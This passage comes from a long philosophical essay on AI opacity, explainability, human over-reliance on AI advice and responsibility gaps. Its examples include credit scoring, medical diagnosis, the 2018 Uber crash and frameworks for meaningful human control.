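| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | +53% |
| Nationality | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | −32% |
| Overall risk | 0.00566 | 0.00584 | +3% |

They conclude that the model is sufficiently fair because it adds little to the bias in the data. The overall figures support this only if an improvement for one group can offset a deterioration for another. The model widened the age and gender differences, and a young applicant gains nothing from its better treatment of foreign workers. The nationality scores are also less certain, because some subgroups were empty and the program could not check whether finances explained the difference.

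Coraglia and colleagues acknowledge that the score of 0.00584 means little by itself. They describe the three published values, which average 0.0063, as examples of the partial results, so a reader cannot recompute the score from them.

They also examined how the pass mark affected profit, assuming for simplicity that a fixed 20 per cent of customers with a history of default would default again. A pass mark of about 620 balanced profit well against the risk that the model added. This is probably the most practical finding for a lender, since changing a pass mark is much easier than rebuilding a model.

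The evaluation provides little evidence about opacity, because anyone can read a scorecard and see how many points each characteristic earns. BRIO uses only inputs and outputs, so it should run equally well on a neural network. The Taiwanese experiments came closer to testing an opaque model, as one of the models combined 200 decision trees.

### Grounds for a complaint

A test of this kind lets people contest a system's behaviour without understanding how it works. If finding 7 women in a sample of 30 leads to a proof of distrust, applicants have reason to demand an investigation, and the employer can challenge the sample or the reference. Neither side learns whether the program penalised career breaks, women's colleges or something else. An applicant also does not learn whether she would have been shortlisted if she were a man. Someone would have to change her application and run the program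 again to find out.

Companies have shown some interest. Two employees of the credit-information company CRIF co-wrote the credit-scoring evaluation. The software is open source, and Primiero, in *[Responsible AI] BRIO*, presents it as the work of MIRAI, a spin-off from the Milan philosophy department. CRIF, the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the consultancy Deloitte sent speakers to the project's closing meeting in July 2025, but their talk titles mention generative AI risks and the companies' own approaches to responsible AI, not BRIO. These records contain no example of a lender, employer or regulator changing a decision because of the tool.

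## Fitting the system to the people who use it

A program can pass every test of its outputs and still do harm because of how people use it. A loan officer may stop reading applications once a score appears beside them, or may overrule the score when it is right. Philosophers of technology study the person and the device together, and argue that opacity depends partly on how the person uses the device.

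### Four relations to one model

The American philosopher Don Ihde founded postphenomenology, a school that examines how particular technologies change people's experience of the world. He distinguished four relations between people and devices.

| Relation | How the person meets the device | AI example | What easily goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Perceives or acts through it, as with glasses | A hearing aid that uses a neural network to suppress noise | The sounds it removes |
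| Hermeneutic | Reads it to learn about something else, as with a thermometer | A risk score on a loan officer's screen | Facts about the applicant that do not affect the score |
| Alterity | Deals with it as if with another person | A chatbot that answers an applicant's questions | That nobody at the bank has checked the answer |
| Background | Ignores it while it works, as with central heating | A filter that discards applications before an officer sees them | That there was a decision at all |

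A bank could use the same credit model in the last three ways without changing its weights. An explanation of the score might help an officer who reads the score, but not one who doesn't know the model is being used as a filter. Chatbots are also hard to fit into the scheme. Mykhailov (2025), in an editorial for the collection *Postphenomenology in the Age of AI*, asks whether AI systems are "quasi-others" in a more radical sense than earlier machines were.

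The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek built on Ihde's work with a theory of technological mediation, the way a device shapes what its users perceive and do. A FutureLearn course page divides mediation into how the world is present for people and how people are present in the world. A credit score makes the applicant appear to the officer as a number. It also changes the officer's job from assessing people to accepting or overruling a program. The outcome also depends on the user's experience and workplace. An officer with a target of 60 files a day will probably use the score differently from one with a target of ten.

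### What doctors and patients attend to

Doctors' attention was selective long before AI. Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules on them. The gorilla went unnoticed by 83 per cent of the radiologists, and eye-tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Kudina and de Boer (2021) use this experiment in *Co-designing diagnosis* to introduce the question of what happens to doctors' attention when they make diagnoses with the help of a program.

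A program can widen what its users look at. Tschandl and colleagues studied a network that recognised one type of skin lesion, pigmented actinic keratosis, well. Doctors tended to look only at the blemish, but the network also used the surrounding skin, where sun damage shows. When the researchers taught medical students to look there too, the students' accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5 to 47.3 per cent.

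In *Rethinking explainability*, Friedrich, Mason and Malone (2022) argue that the debate over black boxes in medicine overlooks how a system mediates between doctor and patient. Critics say that doctors should use only explainable systems, and supporters reply that the benefits matter more. Friedrich and colleagues see explainability as only one feature of that mediation. They argue that it concerns physicians more than patients, and that its absence creates no new problem in the consultation. A clinic that agreed would stop treating explainability as the deciding condition for using a system, and would also ask whether doctors now examine patients less or whether patients have stopped mentioning symptoms that the program has no field for.

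Kudina and de Boer give clinics more specific advice:

- **Discuss the output before acting on it.** Some South Korean hospitals began using machine learning in cancer care in 2016. Teams of at least five doctors compared the program's suggestions, which they could all see on a large screen, with their own. Junior doctors could question their seniors as well as the program.
- **Ask for the patient's story.** The program knows patients only as data, so doctors have to make sure that patients can describe their history and circumstances.
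- **Let doctors help adapt the program.** Ranked or colour-coded suggestions can change a doctor's mind, and some features may be irrelevant to a particular practice.

Some evidence supports the team approach. Tschandl and colleagues found that combining the program's probabilities with several people's judgements produced more correct diagnoses than single doctors or the program alone. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from asking more people.

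The skin-lesion case also counts against playing down explainability, because the students improved as a result of researchers working out which part of the picture the network used. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparency is valuable in healthcare for a similar reason. Practitioners who understand how a model reaches its recommendations can engage with them critically, which also benefits patients. The claim about patients also does not carry over to refused applicants. A patient can usually rely on a doctor who wants the same result, whereas the bank's interests may conflict with the applicant's.

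### Seeing into a tool and seeing through it

People who call for transparent AI want to see how it works. Designers and philosophers of mind often call a tool transparent when its user no longer notices it, as a practised writer forgets the keyboard. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart call the first sense *reflective transparency* and the second *transparency-in-use*.

Reflective transparency can concern a system's data and algorithms, its material side (such as energy use and working conditions), or its effects on the user. People who always navigate by satellite, for instance, may not realise that their sense of direction is changing. Transparency-in-use takes skill, because a user has to learn to read the display easily and operate the device fluently. Both kinds of transparency are relative to a person, as opacity is on Humphreys's definition.

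People need to be able to use a system without thinking about it, and also to inspect and adjust it. A driver using Google Maps in traffic should be able to follow the route without thinking about the software, and constant alerts would be dangerous. The same driver, planning a journey at home, may want to know why the program recommends one road over another and how to change its criteria. Facebook's Edgerank, the algorithm that determined which posts people saw, worked so smoothly that users hardly noticed it, and they had very little chance to inspect or adjust it.

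Improving transparency-in-use can damage reflective transparency. Suppose a bank's officers see a page with the score, the inputs and the date of the last update, and the bank replaces it with a green or red light. Officers work faster and soon stop thinking about the program, but they can no longer see that it has read a blank income field as zero. The model has become more opaque to them, although it hasn't changed. Improving reflective transparency can also damage transparency-in-use, since a page with 40 charts might leave an officer no time to read the application.

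Andrada and colleagues recommend that systems offer some of each, though they doubt that one system can offer much of both. This is sensible, but it leaves designers to decide when to interrupt. The bank could keep the coloured light for routine files and show the full page when a field is blank or an applicant is unlike the bank's past customers.

### Machines that users can repair

Seeing a fault is of limited use to someone who cannot do anything about it. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argued in 1958 that people had become alienated from machines because they knew them only as useful things. A closed machine runs automatically and is hard to modify, even for an expert operator. An *open machine* leaves part of its operation undetermined so that people can adjust it to circumstances, and they can repair or replace its parts separately. Simondon also wanted people to judge machines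 in operation. A ramjet engine, for example, performs badly on the ground but very well at high speed, so a ground test would be misleading.

Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025), in *Openness and Closure*, use the open machine as a standard for XAI. In their example, a bank's system first tells an applicant which factors influenced the decision. It then shows where the data came from and how the bank weighted them, and lets the applicant test changes such as a higher income. Finally, the applicant uses this knowledge to negotiate with the bank, or joins others in demanding new rules.

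By this standard, current XAI is only a start. Most methods help users understand a system without letting them modify or repurpose it, and many platforms try to stop users from "gaming" their systems. Morato and colleagues also worry about explanations that people cannot use. When they asked ChatGPT how it had counted the days between two dates, it displayed Python code. The code may dispel the idea that the program thinks like a person, but many users could not follow it. They argue that without technical education, explanations may leave people as dependent on experts as before.

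A buyer can apply the standard to any explanation tool by asking what somebody can change after reading the explanation. The standard is harder to apply to a neural network, because it has few parts that anyone can replace separately, and retraining it to correct one decision may alter many others. It is easier to make the process around the network adjustable, by letting officers correct a record, add a missing fact or send a case to a colleague. The controls should also differ by role, because an applicant who could adjust the model would have an incentive to make it approve their own loan.

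### Why explanations can look better than they are

Experiments done well before today's chatbots cast doubt on many designers' hope that people would reject bad advice once they could see the reasons behind it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants were asked to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but only some could also see the formula, which used either two inputs or eight.

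People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. Participants who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes. This complicates Watson and Floridi's explanation game, in which Bob succeeds when Alice can predict the model, because better prediction did not produce better decisions here.

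The later experiments suggest the formula distracted people. In one, participants estimated the price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a weakness in the earlier evidence that explanations help people who use AI. They listed eight studies in which explanations had improved people's results, but in every one the AI would have done better by itself. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with help, while the AI was right 87.0 per cent of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI more often raises their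 score, whether or not it informs them.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing how confident the AI was. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more willing to accept its advice in both cases.

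### Making people think first

If people accept an AI's advice too readily, a designer can add *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt the user on purpose, for example by withholding the AI's answer until the user has given one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". According to its review of earlier research, these interruptions reduced over-reliance more than standard explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

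Forcing functions do not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The failure was most marked among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may therefore benefit least from forcing functions despite needing them most.

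### Explanations that people can check

Recent experiments give more encouraging results for some explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) again used LSAT questions and compared four kinds of help.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
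| Its answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The percentages are consistent with an AI that was right on 60 per cent of the questions, since 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 48.5, and the other rows work out the same way. Someone who copied every one of the AI's answers would therefore have scored 60 per cent. Only the group with a language model's explanations scored higher. These explanations helped people use good advice and recover from bad advice, which the explanations in the older experiments had generally failed to do. But this group still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

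*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a result closer to the old pattern. Explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People successfully overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, these results are not evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. The benefit depends largely on how often the AI is right. For an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, these figures would give a gain of 0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3, or about 3.3 percentage points. A bank would make better decisions on average, but its officers would catch no more of the program's mistakes.

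The effort of checking may account for some of the disagreement. Five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Sources can make checking easier. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Explanations and sources also both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

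"Missed payment on 3 March" is a useful explanation for a loan officer, who can quickly check it against the account. "District: −0.3" is much less useful because the officer has no independent way to tell whether the number is reasonable.

### Whether the philosophers saw it coming

The philosophy fits many of these results but did not predict them. Andrada and colleagues say that too much reflective transparency at the wrong moment can hinder action, which describes the apartment experiments well, but their paper appeared after the experiments and does not cite them. Kudina and de Boer likewise used Tschandl and colleagues' findings to illustrate mediation after the findings were known.

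The general claim that devices highlight some things and hide others is also too vague to test. It would have fitted the apartment experiments equally well if the visible formula had helped people notice the extra bathrooms. To make the claim testable, researchers would need to specify in advance what people will miss. For example, they might predict that radiologists who see a heatmap will spend less time looking at the unmarked parts of a scan than radiologists who see only a diagnosis. They could check that with the eye-tracking method from the gorilla experiment.

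Simondon's idea does better, because it implies that people will control a system more effectively if they can alter it. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which dividing data-analysis tasks into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit improved their ability to check and steer the results. The finding supports his case for the open machine, though nothing suggests that the designers got the idea from him.

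Critics also object that postphenomenology describes what technology does without offering guidance on what to do about it. Suppose a study shows that officers pay less attention to applicants' covering letters once they have a score. That could be bad, because the letters explain unusual circumstances, or good, because they reveal an applicant's class and nationality. Judging which it is requires a standard of fairness, which the theory of mediation does not provide. *Beyond the means?* (2025) makes the related criticism that Ihde and Verbeek undermined their own normative aims when they gave up Martin Heidegger's account of the essence of modern technology to study particular devices.

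The objection is only partly right, since Kudina and de Boer do give clinics advice. But a hospital could decide to consult more doctors without any theory of mediation. Mykhailov acknowledges that postphenomenology still lacks a systematic approach to AI, and points to newer work that tries to fill such gaps, including Galit Wellner's guide to regulation. He also summarises Luca Possati's complaint that postphenomenologists have paid too little attention to breakdowns, which matter here because over-reliance causes harm when the advice is wrong.

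### Training the user's judgement

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) advise users to avoid opaque systems by default. They write mainly about armed forces but intend their argument for other fields too. Before using an opaque system, they say, a commander should look for a predictable system or a colleague who could do the job.

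The exception depends on treating judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. Wood and Rebera imagine a commander who can handle an enemy's current movements but would be overwhelmed if a second front opened. She might then let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles when preset conditions are met, and save her attention for harder decisions. They picture this resource as a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Someone who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day close to 0, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary.

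That rule is meant to keep people from losing their skills, but it seems risky. A commander who is close to 0 has little left for an emergency and is less able to notice the system's mistakes. She also has to estimate her exhaustion while exhausted. Wood and Rebera partly address this by asking superiors to take the choice away from people who cannot judge their limits. A safer rule would have her set the limits on the system while she is rested, and keep some judgement in reserve.

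The proposed training is partly technical and partly moral. Users should learn a system's behaviour as a handler learns an animal's, so that they recognise the signs that it is near the limits of its abilities. They also need the humility to admit what they do not understand, and the ability to notice facts outside the system's task. A targeting program may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, a fact that could make a human soldier hesitate to shoot.

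Wood and Rebera report no experiment and hold that many of the qualities they value cannot be quantified. The effects of training could still be measured. A bank could train half of its loan officers, give all of them practice files that include some recommendations it knows to be wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones each group overrules.

Good intuition also needs feedback, which some jobs do not provide. A doctor often finds out whether a diagnosis was right, but a loan officer doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Twenty years of refusals may therefore make the officer more confident but no more accurate. To provide that feedback, the bank would have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise have refused, and tell its officers who repaid.

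## Keeping someone answerable for what the system does

Even a well-trained loan officer will sometimes accept a recommendation that nobody at the bank could have recognised as wrong. The applicant may then find no one to blame. The officer relied on an approved program, the developer never saw the application, and the manager bought a model that had passed its tests. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a case in which a system causes harm but no one seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible.

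### Machines that learn after the sale

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term in its title. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users should not expect a candle to explode.

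Machines that keep learning after the sale disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Reading the weights of its neural network would not have shown an engineer what it had learned. A machine that learns by trial and error will also inevitably make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

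The lift is a weaker example than it seems. The manufacturer could foresee that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes strand people, though it could not predict this particular wait. It could also have added a fixed rule to answer every call within five minutes. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because they thought missed cancers were more dangerous. They could not know which patients would get a false alarm, but they had chosen which kind of mistake would be more common and could explain that choice to a patient.

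### Four gaps, and what opacity has to do with them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps. Opacity matters more for some of these gaps than for others.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Role of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Worsens a gap that large organisations already create |
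| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Can cause the gap by itself |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain and justify decisions to the public | A welfare agency whose contractor cannot or will not say why its software failed | Worsens a gap that also comes from outsourcing and secrecy |
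| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or will to prevent harm in advance | A manager who sincerely thinks that users' privacy is somebody else's concern | Minor, as the main causes are training, business culture and pressure from superiors |

The culpability gap is older than AI. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, none of them may have done anything bad enough to deserve blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Blame normally requires intention, foresight and control, so more people have an honest excuse when a model is opaque. In public agencies, software has also moved much of the discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, so citizens can usually no longer meet the people who exercise it.

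Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps. It is not sufficient because an explanation that experts produce months after a crash does not show that anyone could have foreseen it. It is not necessary because people can be culpable for using a system they know they do not understand, as when a commander knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon and it kills civilians. This second point is also a good answer to Matthias, since it shifts attention from the machine's last action to the earlier decision to use it.

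### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. Having a person involved is not enough, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in an attack without really controlling it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, intended for civilian systems too.

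They adapted both from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to help a person lying in the street and still be unable to go out. The process behind this failure does not respond to reasons in the right way, so someone with this fear is not responsible for failing to help.

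The **tracking** condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. If the facts were different, the system's response should be different too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this condition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which resembles the one that Wachter and colleagues adapted for counterfactual explanations. A classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background would fail the condition, as would the horse classifier that relied on a watermark.

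The "system" includes the people and organisations around the machine. The machine itself does not have to understand moral reasons if a person in the system can respond to them in time. Tracking reasons does not make a system good, because the reasons may be bad. Somebody also has to decide whose reasons are relevant.

The **tracing** condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, and both understands and can fulfill their own moral responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. Drivers may be too drunk to control the car when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

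Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of airline pilots, who normally leave split-second collision avoidance to a program. Pilots should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do their duty, or have someone check for them. If they could not have discovered a fault, the responsibility may lie with the designers, who must not make such checks impossible. By this standard, a supplier that forbids a bank from testing its credit model shares responsibility for what the bank fails to notice.

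### The Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensing system had failed, and the operator on board did not intervene. Prosecutors later charged the operator. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this response relied on a narrow idea of control, in which the operator had control because the car would have responded to her commands.

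Tracking also involves the aims of Uber, which wanted to develop its technology by testing features on public roads before they were safe, and of Arizona's authorities, who wanted to attract technology companies. The car was on the road because of those aims, but the combination of car, operator and company did not respond adequately to a pedestrian's safety. To meet the tracking condition, Uber would have had to keep the car off public roads until either the software or a dependable human backup could respond to people crossing.

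Tracing concerns what the operator was able to do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that nobody had sufficiently studied and trained the skills and motivation that such drivers need. If an operator takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in that time. Uber should have found out whether people can stay alert enough to react that quickly after hours in a car that nearly always drives itself. Its managers were better placed to know the car's limits, but they also needed the will to act on that knowledge.

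An ordinary safety inquiry reached much the same findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the board's report on Arizona's role in the tests. Their conditions therefore revealed nothing about the crash that investigators had missed. The conditions do support a moral claim outside the board's job, that Uber and the authorities share the blame and owe Herzberg's family and the public an explanation.

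### Turning the conditions into requirements

Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) reports that researchers have applied the framework to surgical robots, diagnostic programs, smart homes and military drones. It examines three attempts to make tracking precise enough for designers to use.

- **Good reasons only.** Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, proposes that systems should track normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates the user. An automated car could then refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. But Kozlovski points out that it might also refuse to take a gambler to a casino, which many people would consider none of the car's business.
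- **A moral operating domain.** Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car is meant to work, such as certain roads and weather. Siebert and colleagues would add moral limits. The designers could rule out driving on lawns except in an emergency, and tell the car to ignore the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination.
- **A proximity scale.** Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A wish to steer by hand is proximal, while a general aim such as safety is distal. The car follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. It lets a driver called Lucy take the wheel, but takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstacle.

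The proximity scale comes closest to something a programmer could use, but it orders reasons by distance rather than importance. The law against crossing a solid line and the aim of protecting life are both distal, so if Lucy has to cross the line to avoid a cyclist, the scale does not determine which should take priority.

Tracing is harder still to specify, because its supporters have deliberately left open how much a person must understand. Knowing how a car usually behaves might be enough for a passenger but not for a test operator. None of these three proposals sets a pass mark that a buyer could apply. But the framework has had some influence on policy discussions. Santoni de Sio served on a European Commission expert group on driverless vehicles. In 2020 the group called for a "culture of responsibility" in organisations that design and use such vehicles.

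### When the reasons do not pick a winner

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to determine a choice. Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide the choice, and for many people it would not. The two careers have no common unit of value, and more information or computing power would not provide one.

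Kozlovski thinks this threatens tracking because a system is supposed to weigh the relevant reasons and act on the result. A program advising an officer on a mutiny could assign numbers to justice, deterrence and reconciliation, but the numbers would be falsely precise. He makes the same complaint about the proximity scale, which he thinks requires a common measure of reasons. That seems too harsh, since the car's rule needs only an ordering of reasons.

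Opacity is a bigger problem for tracing. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and there are good reasons for choosing either. The doctor asks why and is told that the first patient is younger. That may be true, but it does not show that age should outweigh whatever favours the second patient, so the doctor still cannot justify the choice to the second patient's family.

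Kozlovski leaves a solution to future research. He mentions a proposal that AI systems make no recommendation in such cases, but warns that this could make them much less useful if the cases are common. In a milder version, the program would present both patients as suitable, and a doctor would choose and record the reasons. The doctor could then answer for the choice. Such a program would also meet the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it, because they require the system to respond to reasons but not to produce a single best answer.

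### Scapegoats

A company might try to satisfy the tracing condition just by naming someone responsible. Kozlovski discusses an example from Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects April's job application on a program's recommendation. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert has good reason to think it fair. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination because he was not in a position to know about it. He also can't explain the decision to April, since he can only pass on the program's output. Dismissing him would give the company someone to blame but would not fix the cause of the discrimination.

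Supporters of the tracing condition reply that it rules this out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want tracing to prevent both scapegoating and impunity, and Kozlovski notes that arbitrarily naming the safety driver would not satisfy the condition. The person must have suitable training, and the technology must leave them able to act.

This is right in principle, but a company that checks its own compliance may decide that a one-day course is enough. An outside examiner could put operators in a simulator, make the car fail without warning and count how often they stop it in time. If even well-trained operators usually fail, the job is impossible, and whoever designed the job should answer for the crashes.

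### The argument that there is no problem

Some philosophers think responsibility gaps are nothing to worry about. On a simple version of this view, if automated cars kill fewer people than human drivers, society should accept that nobody is to blame for the remaining deaths. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this view ignores individual rights and who bears the risk.

Simpson and Müller gave a more careful version in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers reduced both the overall risk and the risk to each person, and kept the tolerance for failure as low as technology allows.

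Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have established what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care for a system whose behaviour depends on manufacturers, programmers, users and new data. Users of an opaque model may also be unable to tell in advance whether it distributes risks fairly.

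They also worry that a limit set by what is technically feasible would leave the decision to engineers. Courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, partly because a profession may protect its own interests. Who sets the standard seems the most important point of disagreement. Simpson and Müller's conclusion that nobody was to blame is reasonable if the public has a say in the standard and the company meets it. Without a public standard, that conclusion may mean only that the company's own experts thought they had done enough.

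### Robbins against requiring explanations

A person who must answer for a decision seems to need an explanation of it, which is one motive for the principle of explicability. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the principle places this requirement on the system when it should apply to the decision. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. The need for a reason depends on what she did, so it would be odd to conclude that children must be explicable. Robbins likewise holds that a decision that can harm someone needs an explanation whether a person or a machine makes it.

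A rule that all AI must be explicable would therefore block useful, low-risk systems. Robbins gives the examples of programs that flag suspicious card payments for the customer to confirm and one that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The latter was 93 per cent accurate, against 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Supporters of explicability can reply that they already limit the principle to socially significant decisions. Robbins answers that the principle then becomes a list of decisions that need explaining and is no longer about AI.

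Robbins is right about the target of the requirement, but his examples are less safe than he suggests. He says that a program for detecting cancerous moles needs no explanation because the only consequence of a positive result is a biopsy. But the program can also miss a cancer, and the patient may then go home untreated. He reports that it works poorly on dark skin but treats this as a matter of accuracy rather than explanation, and testing each group separately would reveal the problem. Emergency operators who use a program to detect cardiac arrest may also start to ignore signs that it has missed, a form of over-reliance that he acknowledges in a footnote.

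Robbins's other argument is a catch-22. If a bank's model refuses a loan and outputs the applicant's debts as the reason, the bank can judge whether that reason is acceptable only if it already knows which reasons are. But if it knows that, he argues, it can write those reasons into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

An institution can know which reasons are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. A bank may be sure that ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant's finances are relevant and that race is not. Those ten facts can occur in 1,024 combinations, and the bank cannot work out from the list alone which combinations usually end in default. It can use machine learning to estimate that from past loans. Staff can still reject any decision that turns out to depend on something outside the list.

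The argument is stronger when nobody knows what the acceptable reasons are. If a diagnostic program lists the exact colour of a patient's eyes as a reason for its diagnosis, a doctor cannot yet tell whether eye colour supports it. Robbins accepts that such an explanation may lead researchers to test a new idea, but it cannot justify the diagnosis until they have done so.

### What the people affected are owed

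Robbins thinks that explanations meant to secure human control should go to whoever uses the system. He says that a loan applicant who hears that her debts are too high for her income cannot tell whether the ratio justified a refusal, whereas a lending expert can. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts instead with the person he calls the responsibility patient. Someone who is responsible *for* something is also responsible *to* this person.

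The traditional conditions for responsibility, which go back to Aristotle, are that people control what they do and know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh accepts both and notes that they are hard to meet with AI. He adds a problem of "many things" to the problem of many hands, since a faulty sensor or a bad connection between components may have made the software fail. But even a banker with enough control and knowledge would owe a refused applicant an answer, because the decision affects her. After an air crash, the airline also owes answers to the passengers' families.

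On this view, people answer for what the system does. A technical explanation is useful when it helps a banker or a judge give reasons, which doesn't require the machine to be fully transparent. Coeckelbergh would not ask more of users of AI than of anyone else. He suggests asking those affected what they want to know. He also questions whether society should allow systems that act too fast for anyone to give reasons beforehand, as in high-frequency trading.

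The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of an explanation. A loan officer needs to know the model's reasons in order to overrule it, and an applicant needs to know them in order to contest the result. The applicant may be the only person who can tell that a reason is false. For example, an expert can judge whether a debt is too large, but the applicant knows that it belongs to somebody else. Robbins allows that other ethical goals, such as contesting a decision, may require telling the applicant the reasons.

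Coeckelbergh holds that the bank owes applicants reasons, but it cannot give a reason that nobody there knows, and the model's good record is not a reason. Robbins would tell the bank not to use an opaque model for such decisions at all. If Coeckelbergh is right, it is hard to see how the bank could refuse that advice.

### Scientists' control over their models

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) applies tracking and tracing to research. Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this literature uses, feared that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science. Ratti asks how much control scientists have actually lost.

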